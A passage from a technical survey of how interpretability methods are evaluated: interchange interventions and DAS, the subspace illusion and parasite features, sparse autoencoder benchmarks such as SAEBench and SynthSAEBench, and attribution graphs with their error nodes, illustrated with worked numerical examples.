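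4. Copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the network gives a higher probability to the algorithm's answer under the same swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, and then measure the IIA on new pairs.

If $R_k$ contains the first $k$ rows of $R$, the third and fourth steps turn the base vector $h_b$ into

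$$h' = h_b + R_k^\top R_k\,(h_s - h_b).$$

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, and patching single neurons as the special case where the transformation leaves the basis unchanged. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that a variant called boundless DAS learns soft boundaries for the subspace, so researchers don't have to choose $k$ by hand.

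### CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, applies interventions of this kind to grammar. If the base is "The key next to the counter" and the source is "The keys next to the counter", swapping the subject's number should make the model prefer "are" to "is". Many continuations are grammatical, so CausalGym measures a change in odds instead of accuracy. If "is" was four times as probable as "are" before the swap and a quarter as probable afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 16. The score is the average of this factor's natural logarithm, which is about 2.8 for this example.

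DAS learns from the behaviour it is later scored on, so it can create an effect as well as find one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that CausalGym includes a control for this, borrowed from older work on probes (classifiers trained to read a variable from a hidden vector). The control measures how much of a score comes from the method's ability to memorise arbitrary pairings.

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a method can separate several attributes of the same thing. MIB includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. If the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source prompt is about Tokyo, swapping the continent variable should change the answer to "Asia", but swapping the country variable should leave it as "Europe". Half of the base prompts are about the swapped attribute, and the answer should change only for those, so a swap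 that has no effect gets about half of the answers right.

MIB's causal-variable track combines these RAVEL questions with addition, IOI and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Entrants upload a featurizer (a function that transforms the hidden vector), its inverse, and the coordinates that should carry the variable. For the multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D, and the source labels them W to Z with the right answer second. Swapping the source's position into the base should produce B, the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's answer letter should produce X. This pair of questions can therefore distinguish two variables that usually change together.

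Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other methods. The simplest swaps the whole vector. The other three learn which coordinates to swap, choosing among neurons, principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) or the features of ready-made SAEs. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, colour questions | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
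|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised, because DAS is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm, and they treat it as a ceiling for the unsupervised methods. But on the country questions it averages 58%, only a little above what a swap with no effect would score, so its lead does not mean that every variable is clearly present.

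SAE features did worse than neurons on average in every comparison that Mueller and colleagues ran. This is a fair test of those SAEs, because the neurons and the SAE features went through the same selection procedure. In the RAVEL results, however, SAE features slightly outperform principal components for all three attributes in both models. Mueller and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that, with the notable exception of the colour questions, SAE features are the worst option apart from the whole vector.

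A high IIA isn't always evidence that a method has isolated a variable. At its best layer, for example, swapping the whole vector scores 100% for the answer letter on the colour questions in Llama. Once a vector contains the final answer, replacing all of it transfers that answer.

The IOI results add some detail to Wang and colleagues' account of the S-Inhibition Heads, whose combined output carries both the position and the identity of the repeated name. When Mueller and colleagues assigned whole heads to the two variables, the best match put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity in 8.10. Using DAS on directions within the heads reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. These errors are still large, since 2.20 corresponds to about 1.5 logits and the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' sentences averaged 3.56.

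The carry variable gave the weakest results. No method did better than chance on Gemma, which splits numbers into separate digits, and the best layer on Llama reached only 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable at all, or may represent it non-linearly. A more flexible map should find a non-linear variable, but it can also score highly when there is no variable to find. Even the rotations that DAS uses are not entirely free of this problem.

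### The subspace illusion

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how patching a direction can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the effect. On an input $x$, the neurons take the values

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad \text{and the output is} \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only the third neuron affects the output. The first also contains $x$, but no later computation uses it. The second would affect the output if it were active, but it is always zero.

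Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the outputs are 1 and 5. Now patch the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two vectors differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base vector:

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The output is exactly what the source would give, so $v$ appears to carry $x$, even though the third neuron actually carries it and still has its base value of 1. Patching either the first or the second neuron alone leaves the output at 1. Patching them together works because the first neuron differs between the two inputs and the second makes that difference affect the output.

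The same thing happens for any pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% and testing on new inputs would not reveal the problem. DAS could also find $v$ by itself, since training only rewards the right output. Looking at the patched vector would reveal the problem, because the second neuron has a value of 2, which it never takes in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues count these patches as unfaithful because they use the network's null space, the directions that have no effect on the output. In a published reply, summarised in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues object that a correct explanation may also use the null space, because an earlier component may write a variable in a different direction from the one in which a later component reads it.

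To see what they mean, suppose a second small network has $h = (x, x)$ and outputs $h_2$. The earlier layer writes $x$ along the diagonal (1, 1), so half of that signal goes to $h_1$, which the output doesn't use. Patching along the diagonal from an input with $x = 5$ into one with $x = 1$ changes $h$ from (1, 1) to (5, 5) and the output from 1 to 5. It would be odd to call this an illusion, since the diagonal is where the network puts $x$.

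The two sides still disagree over whether relying on the null space is enough to discredit a patch. Wu and colleagues seem right that it isn't, but their point does not justify the patch in the first network, whose second neuron plays no part in normal computation. Patching only the neuron that is read distinguishes the two cases, because this still changes the output to 5 in the second network but has no effect in the first.

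### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* extends the worry to signals that the network does use. A neuron could be added to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but connects to nothing, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can link the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject makes the verb plural. The experiment then wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a finding a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They regard Makelov and colleagues' illusion as a special case.

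Some alignment maps make this easier than others. When an experimenter swaps one coordinate of a transformed vector, the change to the original vector is

$$h' = h_b + c\,\big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big),$$

where $r$ is the direction that the map reads and $c$ is the direction in which it writes the difference back. A rotation forces $r$ and $c$ to be the same. A general invertible linear map only requires $r \cdot c = 1$, so it can read from one place and write mostly to another.

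For example, let the first coordinate of a vector be 1 for problems with a carry and −1 for those without, and let the second be a steering direction that is currently 0. The base is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 0). A rotation that reads and writes along the diagonal moves the base to (0, −1), a shift that may be too small to change the output. A linear map that reads along $r = (1, 0)$ and writes along $c = (1, 10)$ moves the base to (−1, −20).

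*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever three conditions hold: the inputs separate cleanly along one direction, a strong enough push along another reliably changes the output, and inputs of the same class lie close enough together that swapping between them does not push the output over the threshold. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained maps that rotate the vector and apply a linear transformation to only two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1, they made the carry controllable across many layers, where rotations had failed. A submission using such maps would score well in MIB's track.

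Three further results suggest that the carry result is spurious. Removing the two-dimensional subspace the map had found lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly seems to depend on it. The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by 10. In a test on grammatical number agreement, by contrast, inputs already lay in the region that produced their own output. Similar maps could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

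The case is stronger for gender than for the carry, because gender should not affect a verb's number in a competent English model, while the carry should affect the tens digit. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that self-repair could also explain the small drop after ablation. Still, all three checks are easy to run, and IIA alone would not have revealed the problem.

### When the map can do the work itself

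Non-linear maps raise a more general problem. In their 2025 paper, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, some alignment map matches any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The assumptions are that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different hidden vectors;
- every layer has some hidden vector that leads to each possible output;
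- the network has enough neurons in a suitable order to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a hidden vector still identifies the input. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input from the vector, calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and store it in the assigned coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can produce a hidden vector that leads to the output the algorithm requires, since the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The map, rather than the network, may then be performing every step of the algorithm.

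Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. For their first task, they trained a small network on two pairs of short vectors to detect whether the vectors match within both pairs or within neither. They then looked in the network for the two intermediate answers, whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair does. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stops keeping the two answers separate, but the fall disappeared with non-linear maps. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

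For IOI, the algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the sentence followed the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but a non-linear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. On the largest model, an eight-layer map's IIA stayed close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to do the task around step 3,000. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

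That pattern is a point in favour of linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks store some variables in other ways. Without the restriction, however, a researcher has no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

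The theorem shows that a map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. One candidate variable, a copy of the first vector in the equality task, stayed near 50% with every map tested, probably because the maps were too small. When the IOI test used names that had not appeared in training, the non-linear map scored poorly. A map that performs the task itself has to learn each name, so new names are a useful test, although the three-neuron example shows that a spurious patch can sometimes pass it.

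### What non-linear training gained in the shared task

The only entrant in the causal-variable track of the 2025 shared task, a team led by Hirlimann, submitted two extensions of DAS. One, which Arad and colleagues call "orthogonal", passes the rotated features through a tanh function, which squashes each value to between −1 and 1. The other, which they call "non-linear", also adds a small MLP. The table again gives average IIA for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in brackets.

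| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Answer position, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Orthogonal | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) | not submitted |
| Non-linear | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | not submitted | 81 (94) |

The gains on RAVEL are substantial. The average score for country rose by 12 points, from slightly above the do-nothing score to well above it. Scores on the colour questions rose only a little, and scores for the carry didn't improve. Arad and colleagues' statement that both methods achieve significant gains across tasks and models is therefore too broad.

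Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' theorem and warn that a non-linear featurizer might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The MLP makes the second method much more flexible, so that method should have scored higher on RAVEL if the featurizers were learning the variable. It did no better than the tanh alone, which gives some reason to think they were not.

The gain may have another explanation. According to the method's description, the MLP is present only during training, so the submitted map may be no more flexible than ordinary DAS during evaluation. In that case, the theorem about non-linear maps would not apply, and the gain would mean that the original DAS baseline had not found the best available rotation. This is plausible, since Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good training settings. If this explanation is right, the improved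 scores are not evidence that Llama stores countries non-linearly.

A rotation can still find a parasite feature, so the higher scores need the same checks as the carry. Removing the subspace for "country" should damage Llama's answers about countries but leave its answers about languages mostly intact. Training the same featurizers on a randomly initialised Llama would show how much of the score they can produce without a trained model. MIB's private IOI test set would test the featurizers on unfamiliar names, where Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed, but the team submitted nothing for IOI.

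## Testing learned feature dictionaries

Interchange interventions require researchers to name a variable before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden vectors, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for. Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so most benchmarks test for properties that good features ought to have. A few use data in which the features are known.

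### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE encodes a hidden vector $x$ as a longer vector $h$, most of whose entries are zero, and then decodes $h$ to approximate $x$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each entry of $h$ a latent. Its value is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that feature's direction. In the basic design, training minimises

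$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The squared error term favors accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' values, so it favors using few latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. L0 is the number of latents active on a typical vector.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest latents for each vector, BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit across a batch of vectors, and JumpReLU SAEs learn activation thresholds. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each vector several times from nested portions of its dictionary, which encourages general concepts to appear in the smallest portion.

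The loss does not depend on what the model does with $x$, so features that the model does not use can still give a low loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, in effect storing each vector as its own entry, without explaining anything.

Sparsity can also distort ordinary concepts. Suppose a model represents "mammal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "pig", so pigs give (1, 1) and other mammals give (1, 0). An SAE with these two directions represents a pig with both latents at 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If its "pig" direction is instead $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, a single latent with a value of $\sqrt{2}$ is enough, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the merged direction. The "mammal" latent then fires for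 every mammal except pigs, a problem known as feature absorption.

### Planting the features in advance

Synthetic data can show how much an SAE's reconstruction quality differs from its feature recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data vector from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0.

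When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

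*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

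Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the planted feature with the most similar direction, then check whether the two are active on the same vectors. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974.

The F1 score is an average over latents, so planted features that no latent matches don't lower it. An SAE can therefore score 0.88 even though its 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features. This partly explains why Matryoshka SAEs do well on SynthSAEBench but poorly in Korznikov and colleagues' test, which counts every missed feature. That test also packed 32 features into each dimension, compared with about 21 in SynthSAEBench.

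In both studies, reconstruction was a poor guide to feature recovery. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed it best, but their latents matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better but recovered the features even worse.

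SAEs fall short even though every planted feature is a linear direction. So the common defence that SAEs do badly on language models because some concepts are not linear directions can't be the whole explanation.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues combine eight metrics to test SAEs on real language models. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

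**Loss recovered** tests reconstruction by its effect on the model. The experimenter replaces the hidden vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token. The score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with reconstructions and $H_0$ the loss with the vectors set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 13.0, the score is 0.98. Zeroing the vectors does so much damage that even a noticeable rise in the loss leaves a score close to 1.

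**Automated interpretability** uses a language model to describe a latent from passages that activate it, and then to predict from the description which other passages will activate it. A high score means the description predicts the latent's activity.

**Sparse probing** starts from labelled text, such as biographies sorted by profession. For each of 35 yes-or-no questions, the experimenter picks the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a classifier on them. If the classifier is highly accurate with only one latent, that latent tracks the concept.

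**RAVEL** uses the questions about cities described earlier and questions about Nobel laureates. A learned mask selects which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so a high score means separate latents control separate attributes. Trained rotations combined with a mask scored 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues use as a ceiling. In MIB's version of this test, SAE features did worse than single neurons.

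The **feature absorption** metric uses words' first letters, which are easy to label. A classifier trained on hidden vectors gives a direction for "starts with S", and sparse probing finds the main latents for that letter. When the main latents account for less of a word's signal than they should, the metric measures the share that comes from other latents. If the main latents contribute 6 units along the direction and others contribute 4, absorption is 4/10. SAEBench reports one minus the average absorption, so a high score means that the main latents fire reliably.

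The **unlearning** test selects latents that are often active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. An SAE scores well if the model then fails biology questions but still answers questions on other subjects correctly.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** begins with a classifier that has learned to predict profession partly from gender, for example because every doctor in its training data was a man. The experimenter sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and checks whether the classifier predicts profession more accurately. A large improvement means that a few latents contained most of the gender signal.

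**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one classifier per class, then zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. If zeroing the "nurse" latents lowers the accuracy of the "nurse" classifier by 25 points and that of the other classifiers by an average of 2, the score for "nurse" is the difference, 23 points. A high score means that the dictionary represents different classes with different latents.

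SAE rankings on these metrics often differ from rankings by reconstruction quality. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on sparse probing, RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, even though they reconstructed hidden vectors less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Basic ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, but those with the largest dictionaries did best at probing with one latent when L0 was above 200.

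The effects of dictionary size and sparsity also vary by metric. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they worsened absorption and lowered SCR scores for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split one concept across several narrow latents. Low L0 often helps interpretability, whereas RAVEL and TPP scores were better at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the metrics into one score.

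### How far to trust the scores

Several SAEBench metrics are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, scored one Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds. He also trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, ranked them by the average similarity between their directions and the planted ones, and checked whether versions of the metrics gave the same order.

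| Metric | Score on the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with feature recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
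| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

The third column shows the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. Automated interpretability and RAVEL cannot be tested on synthetic data because they need real language.

SCR and TPP did worst. With 500 latents removed, SAEs trained on Gemma scored lower on both metrics at the end of training than early on. With 10 latents removed, a perfect dictionary, built from the planted features themselves, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP's correlation was 0.60, but it was even higher, at 0.71, for features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, where it should have been near zero. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics.

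Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, including SCR and TPP. Their advantage probably does not depend on those two, because they also had the best feature recovery in SynthSAEBench.

SAEBench has more trouble with small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable metric he audited was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, which could reliably detect differences as small as 0.004 for one latent. The metrics gave broadly similar rankings of very different SAEs, but their rankings of similar SAEs were almost independent. SAEBench results can therefore support a choice between designs, but not most choices of settings within a design.

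### Does a good score need a trained model?

An SAE trained on a random network should do badly on a metric that detects learned features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the SAEs had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction quality on trained and random models. Interpretability scores fell to chance only in a control that gave the same word a new random embedding each time it appeared.

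A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE trained on it can learn a latent for "Tuesday" that is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The interpretability scores may therefore have been accurate for the random models, even though their features were trivial.

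Earlier work had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen's 2024 study of board-game models found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. In chess, unlike in ordinary text, features can also be checked against the known position of every piece. Heap and colleagues argue that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse in the input. For example, a word like "serendipitous" is rare, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

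Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same for the encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The paper concludes that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, but that is mostly true of the soft-frozen baseline, whose directions can change substantially during training. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can align a soft-frozen direction with a feature far more closely than chance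 would.

The frozen baselines did clearly worse on two tests. For JumpReLU SAEs, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and to 0.60 with a frozen encoder. On RAVEL, a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder. Sparse probing was the worst at distinguishing trained SAEs from frozen baselines, because a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance. A sparse probing score therefore means little without a frozen baseline for comparison.

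### Supervised dictionaries for IOI

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a reference for a natural model by building a dictionary from labels. They described each IOI sentence by its indirect object, its repeated name and which of the two came first. The feature for "indirect object is Mary" is the average hidden vector over sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximate any vector $a$ in the circuit as

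$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{IO first}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average. To change Mary to Alice, the experimenter subtracts Mary's feature and adds Alice's. These edits gave the same prediction as patching in vectors from a real sentence with the new name more than 80% of the time.

Makelov and colleagues then put SAEs through three tests, with the supervised dictionary as the standard:

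1. Replace the vectors with their reconstructions, and separately delete the reconstructions and keep only what the SAE missed. The task should survive the replacement but not the deletion.
2. Search for a few features to remove and add so that the vector comes as close as possible to one from the changed sentence. The search ignores what the features mean, so an SAE can pass with concepts that no researcher thought of.
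3. Check whether features match descriptions such as "the indirect object is Mary and comes first", and whether the features that match well affect the output as described.

SAEs trained only on IOI sentences reconstructed the vectors less well than the supervised dictionary. With up to six feature changes, they could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on ordinary web text learned many interpretable features, but often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect.

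The random baseline, IOI-trained SAEs with frozen random decoders, did much worse at editing than normal IOI-trained SAEs, so the test can detect learning. But SAEs trained on web text, the kind researchers usually use, did no better than this baseline. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

Makelov and colleagues also used the reference to expose a failure they call feature occlusion. The queries of head 10.0, one of the Name Movers, contain both the indirect object and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs learned features for individual indirect objects but few for individual repeated names, whose signal is slightly weaker. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object signal, more features for repeated names appeared. An SAE can therefore miss a signal the model uses when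 a slightly larger one is present in the same vector.

### Steering with SAE features

Another test is whether a feature can make a model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) compares SAEs with simpler ways of doing this. Its prompt templates are used to get a normal answer to an instruction and one that includes a named concept. A good steering method gets the concept into the answer by changing the model's hidden vectors.

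One simple baseline for steering is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another is difference-in-means, which averages the hidden vectors for text with the concept, subtracts the average for text without it, and adds the result to the residual stream. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the steering direction is (2, 0). SAE features steered the model less well than either baseline.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result understates how well SAEs can perform. When they used supervision to select and label the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that AxBench uses as a reference method. This suggests that some of the poor performance came from badly chosen or badly labelled features and not from the dictionary. However, using supervision gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they find features without labelled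 examples.

A direction that steers a model well may not be one the model uses, as with parasite features, so AxBench is a better test of control than of explanation.

### Attribution graphs

SAE features describe what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. To trace computation, researchers train transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In cross-layer transcoders, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

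An attribution graph uses these features to explain one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features and the output logit. Its edges measure how much each node contributes to later nodes when the attention weights are held fixed. Transcoders are never exact, so the graph also has error nodes for the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. With these nodes, the contributions in the graph add up to the model's actual output. Some edges may be interference weights, which arise only because feature directions overlap.

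*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two usual scores. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence from the token embeddings to the output that passes through no error node.

A graph can score much higher on completeness than on replacement. Suppose every node gets 90% of its input from features or embeddings and 10% from errors. Completeness is then 0.90 however long the paths are. But if every path has five links, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence avoids errors. The best transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK* show a similar gap, scoring 0.902 on completeness and 0.617 on replacement over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and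 replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

A perfect replacement score does not show that a graph's nodes are understandable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and notes that using all of them gives a score of 1.0, because there is no error. With 10 to 100 active units, the published Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a similar number of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Replacement scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing graphs with the same number of active features.

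Simplifying the graph can also change the definitions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features and counts only influence that flows through grouped features. An ungrouped feature therefore lowers the score, even though the transcoder found it.

### What error nodes can hide

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph therefore shows how the error affects the output but not what caused the error, so any mechanism the transcoder missed appears as a fixed input. A replacement score of 0.617 means that 38% of the influence passes through error nodes.

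Suppose an MLP computes $3x$, but its transcoder has learned only $2x$. On a prompt where $x = 1$, the transcoder outputs 2 and the error node adds the missing 1, so the total is correct. If an experimenter then raises $x$ to 2, the MLP outputs 6, but the graph gives 5, because the transcoder outputs 4 and the error node stays at 1. The graph was exact on the original prompt only because the error node made up for the third of the computation that the transcoder had not learned.

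For this reason, researchers also test a graph's predictions by perturbing the original model. In a graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", one feature might stand for "opposite" and feed another that raises the logit of "small". If the graph is right, suppressing the "opposite" feature should weaken the later feature and lower that logit by roughly the predicted amount. The experiment has to use the original MLPs, because a replacement model with fixed errors would only test whether the graph is consistent with itself.

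Suppressing almost any set of features can damage an answer, so testing a labelled group requires a baseline. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares each labelled group with a random set that has the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the labelled groups. If suppressing the labelled group has no larger effect than suppressing the random set, the test gives little support to the label.

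A more demanding check removes the error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for an image generator by replacing all 32 of the MLPs it studies with transcoders at once and comparing the resulting images with the original model's on 512 prompts. Errors in early layers carry over into later ones, so the test shows how well the learned features reproduce the model's output without correction.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide whether to keep the SAE's reconstruction error. In SCR and TPP, they change the latents and then add the original error back, so that the result reflects only the chosen latents. Any gender signal that the SAE missed stays in the vector, which rightly counts against the SAE. In RAVEL, the error from "Paris" would stay in a vector that is supposed to resemble "Tokyo". They found that including it often lowered the score by about 0.02, and left it out.

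## Testing written descriptions of features and components

An SAE supplies feature directions without describing what each one represents. Dictionaries contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers now use language models to write most of the descriptions, and often to check them too. A description such as "the word 'cat'" is a claim about when a feature is active, so researchers need a separate test for how the feature affects the model's output.

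### Predicting activations from a description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads the passages on which a neuron is most active, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
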